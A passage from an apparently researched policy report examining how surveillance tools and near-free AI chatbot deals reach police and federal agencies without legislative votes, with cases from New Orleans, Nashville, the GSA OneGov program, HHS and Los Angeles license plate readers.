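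By April 2026, the council had not passed a new law, and nobody outside Project NOLA controlled who went on its lists. Wollenweber also found shared passwords and videos of suspects in folders that anyone with the link could open. A city would normally deal with such problems in a contract, but New Orleans had none. It did have some leverage, because the police had allowed the nonprofit to put cameras on city property and could withdraw that permission, though cameras on private balconies would stay up.

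### Nashville and the Downtown Partnership

Since July 2017, Nashville's council has had to hold a public hearing and vote before the city acquires surveillance technology, even by donation or "without the exchange of monies or consideration". A proposal in late 2025 raised the question of what happens when a nonprofit gets the money.

Tennessee had set aside $15 million for public safety in downtown Nashville. On November 21, Mayor Freddie O'Connell asked the council to approve a *memorandum of understanding*, a written statement of what each side intends to do. The Nashville Downtown Partnership, a nonprofit that provides cleaning and security downtown, would apply for the money instead of the city. The attached list included an armored vehicle, a mobile command center and two software products. LeoSight combines surveillance feeds, and Fivecast uses AI to gather intelligence on people.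 Fivecast's maker says the tool draws on more than 8 billion personal records.

Critics noticed that the system resembled Fusus, software that would have linked private cameras to the police. The council had earlier stalled a contract for Fusus, and LeoSight's head had been a senior executive there. Truthout, which opposed the plan, called it a way around the council. The mayor's office replied that the memorandum provided oversight because it limited the spending to things the city already permitted.

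On December 15, members of the council's budget committee pressed the administration on why the money should go to the Partnership. The state had awarded the grant to a different nonprofit, the District Management Corporation, whose budget the council approves. The council's lawyer said nothing prohibited the city from signing with the corporation instead. An administration official answered that this would leave out the organization doing the work. Councilmember Suara said the arrangement "gives the appearance of trying to circumvent", whatever its intent. Lacy (2025), who spoke against the plan at the meeting, reports these exchanges in *Dispatch from the December 15th Budget and Finance Committee Meeting*.

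Lacy argued that using the corporation would give the council complete oversight of the budget, but the council's record suggests otherwise. Its power over the corporation's budget would have helped only if members had started using it. Truthout reported that the council stopped receiving the downtown improvement districts' budgets in 2004, and that the city's finance department kept paying the Partnership anyway, including more than $40 million since 2019.

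The council's lawyer also said that any surveillance technology the Partnership bought would still need a public hearing and a council vote. That seems right for anything the Partnership gave to the city, but less certain for a system the Partnership kept and ran itself, as Project NOLA does. Truthout noted that the original list did not mention the police in connection with the surveillance software, which left open the possibility that the Partnership would run it. The administration told the committee that the Partnership would probably donate the money and the city would then buy the software with the council's approval.

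Members tried to narrow the list. One amendment removed the product names but kept the word "software", which Councilmember Delishia Porterfield pointed out could mean anything the Partnership later chose to buy. She and a colleague filed another amendment, described as removing surveillance altogether. Lacy replied that the command vehicle and a downtown "tech center" were still on the list and fell under the city's own definition of surveillance technology. As of December 16, the council had not approved the memorandum.

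Supporters argued that without the memorandum, the Partnership could spend the money on anything the grant allowed, and the council's staff confirmed this. The argument was hard to answer, because a council that voted no to protect its authority might have ended up with less of it. Lacy replied that a no vote would let the council insist on an agreement with the corporation. Either way, the state held the stronger position because it controlled the money.

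### Is a higher legislature's approval enough?

Defenders of shared systems can argue that state and national legislatures are elected too, but elected bodies had very different amounts of influence in these three cases.

| System | Owner | Elected approval | Who could end local officers' access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition searches, Louisiana | State | City council, 2022, after years of use | The council or the state |
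| Project NOLA alerts | Private nonprofit | None | Police chief, Project NOLA, or the council by a new law |
| Nashville downtown tools (proposed) | Downtown Partnership, unless donated | State, for the money | The state, or the council for tools given to the city |

The defense is strongest for the fusion center, which is part of a state government that voters can replace. It is weaker in Nashville, where the state had chosen a purpose and a sum, but the list of tools came from what an administration official called "conversations" between city departments and the Partnership. It doesn't apply to Project NOLA, since private donors and camera hosts paid for the network. State agencies used it, but their use doesn't amount to legislative approval.

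A higher legislature can also overrule a city's limits. Since August 2025, Louisiana's Act 399 has made it a felony for local officials to intentionally ignore or refuse a formal request for cooperation from federal immigration authorities. New Orleans's proposed ordinance would have barred the use of facial recognition data for immigration enforcement, so an officer who followed it might have broken state law. Councilmember JP Morrell summed up the state law as "If you don't cooperate with ICE, you go to jail" (ICE is US Immigration and Customs Enforcement). This conflict persuaded him to oppose the ordinance, according to *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025). Louisiana's legislature is as democratic as the city's council, but it represents a different majority, so state approval can't replace local approval when the two disagree about what the police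 should do.

The same law complicates the case for bringing these systems under city control. Whittington feared that state or federal officials could take over a facial recognition system the city had built. Lagarde claimed that his private ownership offered some protection because he would refuse to run searches for immigration agents. The ACLU doubted this because immigration authorities could subpoena his data. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor who studies police data, told French that it is very hard to keep the government from lawfully using data once they are collected. A council worried about immigration enforcement may care more about whether the data exist than about who owns the cameras.

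Cities can still refuse some kinds of cooperation. In February 2026, New Orleans's new mayor, Helena Moreno, barred public officials from signing *287(g) agreements*, through which ICE deputizes local police to enforce immigration law, according to the City of New Orleans (2026). Her order works because these agreements require a signature. A similar rule would not have covered Project NOLA's alerts, because officers only had to download an app to receive them.

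The other defense is that sharing a system saves money. A town with a dozen officers can't sensibly run its own facial recognition system, and with a shared one it doesn't have to buy or maintain the system or hire technical staff. San Diego's $418,000 grant, divided among the 25 agencies using the software by late 2013, came to less than $17,000 each. That leaves out running costs, but it is still a large saving. Pooling can also help a small department get stricter rules than it would have written alone.

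Those savings don't depend on skipping the local vote. The regional or state body can buy one system for everyone, while each council decides whether its officers may use it and what they must report. New Orleans's council did this with the fusion center in 2022, when it voted on a service that the city was not buying.

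## Do near-free AI deals escape scrutiny in national governments?

Most of the cases so far involve local police. The US federal government is a good test of whether the same thing happens elsewhere, because in 2025 several leading AI companies began offering their chatbots to every federal agency for a dollar or less. A chatbot that drafts letters is less worrying than a camera network, though the staff who use it may handle health or benefits records. Congress should also be harder to bypass than a city council, because federal law limits what agencies can accept for free.

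### What federal law says about free help

The Antideficiency Act prohibits federal agencies from spending more than Congress has appropriated. It also bars officials from accepting "voluntary services" except in emergencies that threaten human life or property, according to the U.S. Code's *Limitation on voluntary services* (2011). The worry is that someone who works unpaid could later bill the government, which might then owe money that Congress never approved.

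The Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires officials who receive money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury, and they can't spend it without permission from Congress. A related rule bars agencies from *augmenting* their appropriations, which means adding to them with outside money, unless a statute allows it. In 2005 GAO, whose lawyers interpret these rules for Congress, told the National Institutes of Health that neither it nor a contractor could charge conference guests a fee to cover their meals. *No-Cost Contracts for Event Planning Services* (2007), a GAO opinion that Senator Barbara Mikulski had requested, describes that case. Congress can grant exceptions, and in 2006 it let the Defense Department keep its conference fees. An agency also generally needs a statute before it can keep donated money for its own programs. A federal agency without one could not have accepted the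 $3 million in cash that a foundation offered San Francisco's police.

The rules are much looser for services. In 2003 GAO reviewed a plan by the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings and purchasing for other agencies. GSA wanted to use real estate brokers who would charge it nothing and earn commissions from landlords. GAO found that neither the Miscellaneous Receipts Act nor the rule against augmentation applied, because GSA would receive services, not money. The ban on voluntary services didn't apply either, since GAO does not treat work under a formal contract as voluntary. GAO had taken this view since a 1928 case in which a contractor recorded Federal Trade Commission proceedings for free in return for the exclusive right to sell the transcripts.

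An agency can accept free services without special permission from Congress if it signs a *no-cost contract*, under which it owes nothing and the vendor expects no payment. It can also accept them if the person offering them agrees in writing, in advance, to work without pay and give up any future claim to it. GAO enforces this requirement strictly. Between February 2010 and April 2011, the Treasury Department used four unpaid people, three of whom wrote daily briefings on European financial markets. Treasury argued that they had waived their pay orally. GAO ruled in *Department of the Treasury--Acceptance of Voluntary Services* (2014) that oral waivers were not enough and that Treasury had broken the law.

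### When is a free software trial lawful?

Suppose a company offers a civilian agency its chatbot free for 90 days, for 1,000 employees. Before anyone logs in, the agency needs written terms that set the price at zero and give the company no claim to payment. The company can't charge for heavy use or automatically convert the trial into a paid subscription, because either could leave the agency owing money. The company may still hope to sell a subscription afterward, since that hope doesn't give it a claim to payment.

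GAO's *No-Cost Contracts Frequently Asked Questions* (2008) explains that the main federal competition law covers no-cost contracts at civilian agencies but not at military agencies. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the general rulebook for federal purchasing, covers neither because it applies only to purchases made with appropriated money. So our civilian agency can't simply pick a favorite company, although much of the usual procurement process doesn't apply to it. A military agency would have even more freedom.

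Legislators often control agencies by refusing to let them spend on something. In 2008 GAO had no case law on whether an agency could get the forbidden thing for free, but it thought that a no-cost contract of this kind would not break the ban on voluntary services, because the agency would owe nothing. It added only that the agency should bear in mind that it was getting a service in return. Opponents could argue that Congress pays the salaries of the employees using the tool, but GAO did not address that. This is probably the largest gap in the federal rules, because it suggests that refusing to fund a tool might not stop an agency from using it.

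GAO also recommended that agencies weigh conflicts of interest, choose vendors openly and consider the cost to the government as a whole. But Congress would not automatically hear about a lawful trial. The agency doesn't need to request money for it, so the appropriations committees have nothing to review. Agencies must report violations of the Antideficiency Act to Congress, but a properly drafted trial isn't a violation, and an improper one gets reported only if someone notices it. Treasury's inspector general asked GAO about the four unpaid workers about 20 months after the last of them left.

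Members of Congress can still find out in other ways, but only if someone decides to look. Federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, and Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) used one to report that the Office of Personnel Management was piloting Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. A committee can also hold a hearing or ask GAO to investigate.

### A chatbot for a dollar

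Prices in GSA's OneGov program ranged from nothing to $1 per agency. On August 6, 2025, GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, for $1 for a year. Six days later, GSA (2025) announced the same price for Claude, for agencies in all three branches of government. The Claude offer extended to members of Congress, pending their approval, so legislators could use a product from a deal they oversee. GSA (2025) then added Google's Gemini at $0.47 per agency. An agreement with xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, included what GSA (2025) called an "upgrade path" to subscriptions with more features and higher usage limits.

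Before the near-free deal, ChatGPT Enterprise cost $191 per user per year, or $191,000 for an agency with 1,000 users, according to a GSA spokesperson quoted in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for the AI products, giving about 3.4 million people access, according to a GSA official quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). The number of agencies is probably lower, since one agency could order several chatbots. These figures also don't show how many people used the tools regularly.

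The three best-known offers had all been due to end on September 30, 2026.

| Product | First price | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | Replaced on October 1 by 50% off metered use, until the end of 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency | Extended to October 31, then replaced by 40% off metered use |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Extended twice, most recently to February 28, 2027 |

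The ChatGPT terms come from GSA (2026), the Claude terms from *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026), and the latest date for Gemini from *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) lists the first Claude price as $1 per user, but GSA's own announcement lists it as $1 per agency.

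### Objections that nobody ruled on

Ask Sage, a small Virginia company that sells AI tools to government, filed protests with GAO arguing that a $1 unlimited license was not a normal commercial price, that the products did not meet federal security requirements, and that the deals risked *vendor lock-in*, in which agencies come to depend on a supplier and find it hard to leave. Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) reported that the company raised much the same objections to the Google deal. Ask Sage was a competitor with an interest in the outcome, and its security complaint did not apply equally to every product, since GSA said that one version of Claude supported work at a high federal security level.

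GAO never decided whether Ask Sage was right. The $1 offer changed the price list of an existing GSA contract held by Carahsoft, a government software reseller. That contract covered products from more than 300 companies, and GSA had added ChatGPT to it in June 2024. In *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), GAO dismissed the protest because it generally reviews the award of contracts, not how agencies manage them afterward. It makes an exception for changes beyond a contract's original scope, but only a company that could have bid for the contract can protest on that ground. Ask Sage sold its own products through Carahsoft, so GAO treated it as a supplier rather than a potential bidder. GAO dismissed the protest over Claude on the same day and for the same reason, in another decision titled *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025).

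This resembles the case of the Flock settings in Mountain View, California, where a big change came under a contract the city already had. Objections to the deals did reach the legislative branch, because GAO works for Congress. But GAO was settling disputes between companies, and under its rules it had no reason to consider whether accepting the price was wise.

### What agencies paid once the offers ended

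Jessica Tillipman, who runs the government procurement law program at George Washington University, argued that a nominal price makes adoption look low-risk while the real costs come later, and that the leverage agencies had at the start "will not survive renewal". She thought people would stay with a tool because they were used to it and found moving their work too much trouble, and she doubted that the software itself would trap them.

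The new terms partly bear her out. An agency that had paid $1 for a year of ChatGPT now pays for every *token*, the small chunk of text AI companies use to measure usage. But agencies also got half off, with no minimum order and more than two years of stable discounts, which suggests GSA still had some bargaining power. It had three large companies competing for the same customers, and OpenAI's subscriptions did not renew automatically, unlike the plate reader contract in Kent, Washington. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said the original offers existed because agencies wanted to try new technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition. This is a reasonable argument, and also the usual one for police pilots.

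Metered prices make budgeting harder. With a price per user, an agency can multiply the price by its number of staff to know the year's bill in advance. With a price per token, the bill depends on how much people use the tool, and Wilkinson cited an analyst at the research firm Forrester who said that a small group of heavy users can account for much of the cost. GSA warns agencies that usage costs can grow quickly and advises them to set limits. An agency without limits could run up a bill larger than its available funds, which the Antideficiency Act was written to prevent.

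Congress also had little chance to examine the new prices before they applied. The federal budget year begins on October 1, and in August GSA was still not answering questions about renewals. It announced the ChatGPT terms in September, long after agencies had drawn up their budget requests. GSA was more open about its own AI platform, USAi, which had been free to agencies. MeriTalk's *GSA Weighs Cost Model for USAi Platform in 2027* (2026) reported that GSA's fiscal 2027 budget document included a plan to start charging for it. The charges began in September 2026, according to FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, so anyone in Congress who had read the budget document could have asked about them beforehand.

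### Dependence at the health department

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the best case for testing whether a near-free price leads to dependence. FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide* reported that staff got Claude a couple of months after they got ChatGPT. In February 2026, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products, and HHS cut off its employees' access. In NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*, one person at the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, said the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts".

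The dollar offer had existed for less than eighteen months, so the low price can't have caused all of that dependence. The FDA also began moving its chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini, so switching was possible.

By October, HHS was using Claude again, and it announced plans to pay Anthropic for continued service without open competition while it prepared a competitive purchase. HHS said the requirement was "continuity of the existing Claude deployment" (Alder, 2026, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*). But the tasks it listed were fairly general, including chat, drafting, summarizing and data analysis, and ChatGPT, which HHS had rolled out earlier, can do them too. Tillipman thought the notice amounted to an admission of dependence. That seems right, but the notice doesn't make clear which agreement the award would continue, so it doesn't prove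 that the $1 offer led to the noncompetitive purchase.

HHS adopted Claude, dropped it, took it up again and planned to pay for it, all without needing a vote in Congress. If Congress hasn't passed rules on how an agency may use AI, the agency's agreement with the company sets many of them. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Tillipman called this general approach "regulation by contract" and judged it flexible but badly inadequate.

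### Did Congress lose a vote?

On the evidence so far, the token-price federal AI deals look like steep discounts under existing oversight, and it would be an exaggeration to say they bypass Congress. In Denver, a free extension kept license plate readers running without the council vote that the full price would have required, but federal software purchases have no general price threshold that triggers a vote. Congress does set one for buildings, and GSA needs committee approval for projects above $3.96 million, a limit it wants to raise to $75 million. Agencies normally buy office software with broad sums that Congress has already appropriated, and they could have bought ChatGPT that way even at $191 per user. The OneGov offers were also public from the day they began, and the law treats a purchase for $1 of appropriated money as an ordinary purchase, subject to the Federal Acquisition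 Regulation.

The price of a dollar per agency did weaken an indirect check, because agencies didn't have to justify a large expense. One ChatGPT subscription at the old price for each of the 3.5 million employees who GSA says gained access to AI tools would have cost about $670 million a year. Agencies would never have bought that many, because they would have had to ask Congress for more money or cut something else, and committees would then have had a reason to ask which employees needed a chatbot and why. GSA counts about $1.4 billion in savings from the AI agreements, but taxpayers saved less than that, because agencies would not have bought so many subscriptions without the discount.

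The evidence that AI tools bypass scrutiny is stronger for those that employees start using on their own, as many police officers did with Clearview. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, a federal agency, also used Clearview before signing a paid contract. An employee who clicks "accept" on a free account may have no authority to sign for the agency, and a company's standard terms may not contain the waiver that GAO requires. FedScoop cited a 2026 Thomson Reuters study in which 27 percent of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organization had not approved. That figure isn't limited to federal staff or free tools, but it supports the case for the dollar deals, because an agency that gives its staff an approved chatbot at least knows which one they have. FedScoop also raised the possibility that taking the chatbot away would push more staff toward unapproved tools.

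## What is lost without a vote, and what is said for outside funding?

Congress would probably have gained little from voting on each of the dollar chatbots, but skipping a vote matters when the vote would have produced something useful. That could be a public record that the tool exists, a use policy (written rules on who may use the tool, for what purposes, how long to keep its data, and whether to share it), contract terms on who can see the data, evidence that the tool works, or a refusal. License plate readers are the best test of whether cities lost these things, because they have reached police by nearly every route described so far, and researchers, reporters and auditors spent much of 2025 and 2026 finding out who had searched their data.

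### Who searched the plate data

A police department with Flock cameras can keep its recordings to itself or share them with named agencies, its state or the whole country. Changing these settings doesn't require a new purchase, as in Mountain View.

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Washington State, where the law limits local help with immigration enforcement. For *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), the University of Washington Center for Human Rights asked 48 agencies for their Flock records and got them from 35. At least eight appeared to have turned on direct sharing with the US Border Patrol at some point in 2025. Between May and August, Border Patrol agents searched the data of at least ten other police departments that had not explicitly authorized them to. The researchers could not tell whether Flock had given the agents access or local police had turned on nationwide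 sharing. Police in Auburn, Lakewood and Renton told Government Technology that they learned of the searches from the researchers, although Auburn and Lakewood had apparently turned on direct sharing.

US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, had no contract with Flock, but the company said the agency had taken part in a previously undisclosed pilot program. Flock paused its federal pilots in August 2025, according to an Associated Press story carried by Capitol Fax (2025). That week, Illinois's secretary of state announced that the agency had accessed license plate data there in violation of a 2023 state law, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). He did not say that the agency's agents had been looking for immigrants. State grants to fight retail crime had paid for a large network of new cameras in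 Illinois, Unraveled Press' *Eyes on the heartland* reported, so the state had both funded the cameras and restricted this use of them.

Between June 2024 and April 2025, while Denver's cameras were on a pilot, outside police ran more than 1,400 immigration-related searches that included them. Colorado Newsline's *Frequent immigration-related searches of Denver Flock camera data revealed in logs* based the count on the Denver police department's audit logs. Mayor Johnston later said there was no evidence that anyone had used Denver's data for civil immigration enforcement, according to CBS News. The count and his statement could both be true, because Flock's logs record the reason an officer typed in but not the outcome of the search.

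California bars its police from sharing license plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies, but federal agencies gained access there too. *Pleasanton PD admits feds previously had access to license plate reader data* (Trujano, 2026) reports that a citizens' coalition discovered the access through a records request. *Chico PD Confirms ICE Access, Data Loss in New Report* (American Community Media, 2026) describes a police report that federal immigration authorities were still using Chico's readers in the summer of 2026.

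A regional fusion center ran the 299 illegal searches of San Francisco's license-plate data, mentioned earlier, for federal and out-of-state agencies. Police said the searches were 0.005 percent of a year's inquiries and that the department had not identified ICE or DHS among the requesting agencies, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. In an earlier and far larger lapse, out-of-state agencies accessed the city's data 1.6 million times between 2024 and 2025, according to a San Francisco Standard report cited in *Feds 'improperly' accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds* (Vân Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros, 2026).

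Missing votes don't explain all of this. San Francisco already had a surveillance ordinance. Everett's council voted for its cameras more than once, yet the city refused to give the Washington researchers its log of outside searches, arguing that the log was not a public record because the city had never reviewed it. A council that approves cameras without asking about the settings has not controlled the data. Nobody has compared cities that voted with cities that didn't.

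Still, council attention made a difference in some places. Denver's police withdrew their data from Flock's national directory on April 8, 2025, after opposition from the council, according to a Colorado Sun fact check (Tingley, 2026). The council rejected the contract extension four weeks later. But police elsewhere in Colorado could still search Denver's data, and Loveland's police shared their access with a federal agent, who ran 26 ICE-related searches that month.

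The city council in Austin, Texas, set conditions when it authorized a one-year trial of license plate readers in 2022. Police had to delete the data after seven days and could share them only on written request, for certain crimes. In the first nine months, police received and granted three requests, according to the Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader Audit Report* (2025). Other agencies had asked but were unwilling or unable to complete the process. The auditors also warned that unclear wording in the Flock contract might let the company keep some data longer than the council allowed and share them with outside police.

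### What Los Angeles had in writing

In July 2026, the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General published its *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field*, which compared the paperwork for license plate readers acquired in different ways. The table covers three groups of cameras.

| Cameras | How the police got them | Terms on data |
|---|---|---|
| 60 on poles, from Motorola | Federal grant | Contract bans giving data to ICE and lets police audit the company yearly |
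| 50 on poles, from Flock | Free loan after the January 2025 Palisades fire | Memorandum without the city attorney's signature, and with no terms on data breaches |
| About 1,500 in patrol cars, from Axon | Feature added to an existing contract | City owns the data, but no agreement protects them inside Flock's search system |

The cameras bought with a grant had the strictest terms, so outside money does not always mean weak protection. The police bought them under a formal contract that the city attorney signed. The loaned cameras were free, and the city's lawyers apparently never approved the terms. The loan memorandum was meant to last six months, but the cameras were still on loan almost 18 months after it took effect. A separate memorandum with Flock, which ran from June 2023 to June 2026, let the company use recordings for any purpose.

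These gaps matter because the Los Angeles police share plate data with 15 other California agencies, under agreements that forbid passing the data on but don't require audits. Privacy advocates discovered in 2019 that one of the 15, the San Luis Obispo County sheriff's office, had given federal immigration officials access to its own plate data, according to Sabino (2026), in *How Border Patrol Is Helping Local Cops Expand Surveillance in California*.

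There is no direct evidence that immigration agents searched Los Angeles's data. In July 2025, the police department's technology staff checked its two search systems for the words "ICE" and "immigration" and found no searches that used them. That is somewhat reassuring, but an officer could have typed a vaguer reason. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reported that in March 2026 a police commissioner asked how the department could be "so confident" that federal authorities weren't getting in, and the chief said he had ordered an audit.

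On July 14, the police commission approved the inspector general's recommendation to suspend new plate readers (MyNewsLA, *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks*, 2026). Any new contract would need public input and a commission vote (Los Angeles Council District 13, *What the Flock is going on with Mass Surveillance in LA?*, 2026). The inspector general wanted the commission's approval to be required at any price, even when no money changed hands. Commissioners are appointed, not elected, but this rule would cover free loans, which a price threshold misses. The commission could still approve such deals, and it approved Axon's free pilot ten weeks later.

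### What 337 recovered cars can show

The inspector general also tried to measure what the cameras achieved. His staff took the alerts that Axon's patrol car cameras sent officers from August 1 to September 30, 2025, removed duplicates, and sorted the rest by what officers did next.

| Result over two months | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts | About 50,180 |
| Different license plates behind those alerts | 5,911 |
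| Alerts with no action recorded, after removing duplicates | 4,575 |
| Stolen vehicles recovered | 337 |
| Alerts on cars that turned out not to be stolen | 161 |
| Arrests | 74 |
| Vehicle pursuits | 9 |

The 337 recoveries are a benefit, and at that rate police would recover about 2,000 cars a year. But 161 alerts, roughly one for every two cars recovered, were for cars that weren't stolen. In those cases the camera had read the plate correctly, so the problem was probably the list. A plate can stay on a list after police have found the car, for example, and changing vendors would not fix that.

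A mistaken alert can be dangerous. In 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests, officers used "high-risk" tactics, which means calling for backup, drawing weapons and ordering people out of the car. The inspector general reviewed body camera video only for stops that ended in an arrest, so it is unclear how many of the 161 drivers were stopped, or how many were stopped at gunpoint.

The review had no comparison group, so it could not show how many of the 337 cars police would have found anyway. Officers' records were also poor. The software let them choose only one outcome per alert and recorded "no action taken" if they chose none. The inspector general warned that the results could not be considered complete or accurate. The results also leave out detectives' use of the data in investigations, which the department considers especially valuable.

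The figures also cover only cameras inside patrol cars. Every loaned or donated camera was mounted on a pole, as were 60 of those bought with the federal grant. Citing the 337 cars in favor of accepting donated cameras, or the 161 alerts against it, therefore relies on evidence about different equipment.

The police put roof-mounted readers first in Newton Division, where car thefts had gone up, and spread the rest across the city by March 2026. They could have roughly estimated the effect by comparing thefts and recoveries in divisions that had the cameras with those in divisions still waiting. Looking at Newton alone would mislead, because a sudden rise in thefts often fades without any new technology. A council vote doesn't guarantee such a comparison, but a council can ask for one before the cameras go up.

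### Do free trials produce better evidence?

Supporters of free trials argue that a city should test a tool before committing public money to it, and this is probably their best argument. Johnson, Silva and colleagues, who interviewed city employees about buying AI, found that cities often had to sign a contract before they could use a vendor's system. Several employees regretted the terms after problems appeared, and by then it was often too late to renegotiate. A trial lets a city find such problems before it signs.

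But a trial is a test only if someone decides beforehand what to measure. Austin's council listed eight things for police to report, including the number of plates scanned, matches, arrests, prosecutions and data-sharing requests, and told the city auditor to check the results. In the first nine months there were 13,122 matches from the main lists of wanted plates, 165 arrests, about 133 prosecutions and one missing or endangered person found. The auditors read all 286 forms officers filled in after stops and found no unjustified stops. That doesn't necessarily mean Austin's police are more careful than those in Los Angeles, because the auditors relied on officers' own accounts and counted unjustified stops, not mistaken alerts.

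Austin's trial had weaknesses too. Staff failed to save some scan counts before the seven-day deletion, so the total of about 75 million scans is an estimate. None of the eight measures had a threshold for keeping the cameras. The trial also grew from 40 fixed cameras to include nearly 500 more on police cars by April 2025. Even so, the council had decided what it wanted to know, and the public could read the answers. Austin later canceled or suspended its Flock contract, according to the University of Washington Center for Human Rights.

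Denver's council seems to have set no such list for the free trials, and the police and the mayor's office chose which successes to publish. Fall River could judge its gunshot detector because the company had promised 90 percent accuracy. A free trial can have good measures of success, but the vendor has little reason to insist on them, and the council can't insist on them if it hasn't voted.

### Speed, fairness and expertise

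Police also argue that delay does harm. Police quoted in WYSU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* (2026) said Columbus, Ohio, would solve "fewer crimes" without its plate readers. San Francisco's chief called them a cornerstone of the city's real-time crime center, according to the San Francisco Police Commission (2026). Austin followed a careful process, and 18 months passed between the council's authorization and the first cameras. By contrast, the Los Angeles police signed for 50 loaned cameras on January 23, 2025, the same month as the Palisades fire. A burned, empty neighborhood is a good reason to act before a full review, but a much weaker reason to keep the cameras for another year and a half without one.

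Whether outside funding helps poorer places depends on the kind of funding. In Los Angeles, the 60 pole cameras bought with the federal grant went to 18 police areas, and the 77th Street area of South Los Angeles got the most, with eight. Homeowners' associations donated the money for the police foundation's 49 cameras, which all went to the West Los Angeles area. Donated equipment tends to go where the donors are, while a public grant can spread equipment more evenly. But a poorer city may find it harder to pay for a subscription after the grant ends.

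One argument against relying on council votes is that councils often lack the expertise to question the police and would approve the tool anyway. In 2025, the elected board of San Luis Obispo County, on California's coast, approved $45,000 for more plate readers as part of the annual budget. The money came from Operation Stonegarden, the federal border security grant. Bruce Gibson, a board member, told Sabino that nobody had discussed the cameras. He said the board usually defers to the sheriff's choice of contractor, especially when the money doesn't come from the county's general funds. Possible policy problems "didn't enter my consciousness" until reports of Flock misuse became more obvious, he said.

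So a vote can be nearly worthless, though Gibson's account suggests that outside funding was part of the reason. The most useful questions don't require technical knowledge. Austin's council members did not need to understand image recognition to decide that police should delete plate data after seven days, which the auditors found was the shortest period among the police departments they compared. Los Angeles stores its plate data for five years.

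Councils don't always approve what police want, as the votes in Denver and Los Angeles showed. DeFlock The USA, a group that campaigns against plate readers, reports in *San Diego Pulls the Plug on 500 License Plate Cameras* (2026) that San Diego's council voted to shut off all of the city's roughly 500 cameras. How often councils refuse such requests is uncertain.

A vote can also create lasting records. San Francisco police publish a report twice a year on their live monitoring of cameras the city doesn't own, because an ordinance requires it, according to the department's *Q1/Q2 2026, Bi-annual Report* (2026). New Orleans had a reporting rule too, but police left the Project NOLA arrests out of their reports. Los Angeles's technology staff inspect officers' plate searches every month but don't formally document the results, so the public has no record of them to request.

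### How common is outside funding?

There is no complete count of AI tools that reached government agencies through outside funding. Even plate readers are hard to count. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights said there was no comprehensive data on the spread of Flock systems, and cited an estimate that at least 80 cities, six counties and three tribal governments in Washington State used them. Flock has reported more than 80,000 cameras in 49 states. Neither figure shows who paid for the systems or whether a council voted on them.

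Los Angeles is a rare case where someone has traced the money. Of the 298 pole-mounted plate readers whose data the police could use in July 2026, the federal grant had paid for 60, the police foundation had paid for 49, and Flock had lent 50. These outside sources supplied 159 cameras, or 53 percent, and two council districts had paid for the other 139. One city's figures can't represent the whole country, and the share depends on whether you count the 1,500 readers inside patrol cars.

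Sabino found that California departments had received at least $760,000 in Operation Stonegarden grants for plate readers in the grant period that began in 2024. That figure covers only one program in one state. Free trials are probably the hardest to count, and the scale of Clearview's trials became known only through a leak.

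## Do surveillance approval ordinances close the gap?

The Los Angeles inspector general wanted police to need approval for new plate readers, even free ones. Some cities already have such a rule. A *surveillance approval ordinance* is a local law that requires an elected council to vote before an agency seeks, acquires or uses surveillance technology, whatever it costs. The rule depends on what the tool can do, so it covers a free camera as well as a $2 million camera network, but not an expensive payroll system.

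Many of these laws build on the ACLU's Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS) model, which was partly a response to outside funding. ACLU of Massachusetts' *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS)* argues that police have received billions of dollars in federal anti-terrorism grants since 9/11 and have spent hundreds of millions on surveillance equipment, usually without public debate. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report from the criminal defense lawyers' association NACDL, found that almost all of the ordinances require elected bodies to approve new tools. Most also require the department to write an impact report and a use policy first.

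### How the wording fits the earlier cases

The ACLU's *CCOPS Model Bill* (2024) requires a public hearing and a council vote before a city agency applies for a grant for surveillance technology, or solicits or accepts donations for it. An agency also needs a vote before it acquires or borrows a new tool, "whether or not that acquisition is made through the exchange of monies". Austin City Council's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), a resolution setting out what the city's ordinance had to contain, requires departments to get approval before they use a tool, or the information it provides, in a way the council has not already approved. They also need approval before they sign an agreement with an outside body to acquire, share or use a tool.

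The table applies this wording to cases from earlier sections.

| Route | Earlier case | Words that would have required a vote | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free trial | Skydio drones in Denver | "acquiring or borrowing" | Officers who open free accounts on their own |
| Gift | Palantir software in Los Angeles | "in-kind or other donations" | A charity that keeps the tool and lets police use it |
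| Grant | Seattle's drone | "acquiring" | Police who describe the purchase vaguely |
| Shared access | Project NOLA's alerts | using "the information it provides" | Police who say that receiving results isn't use |

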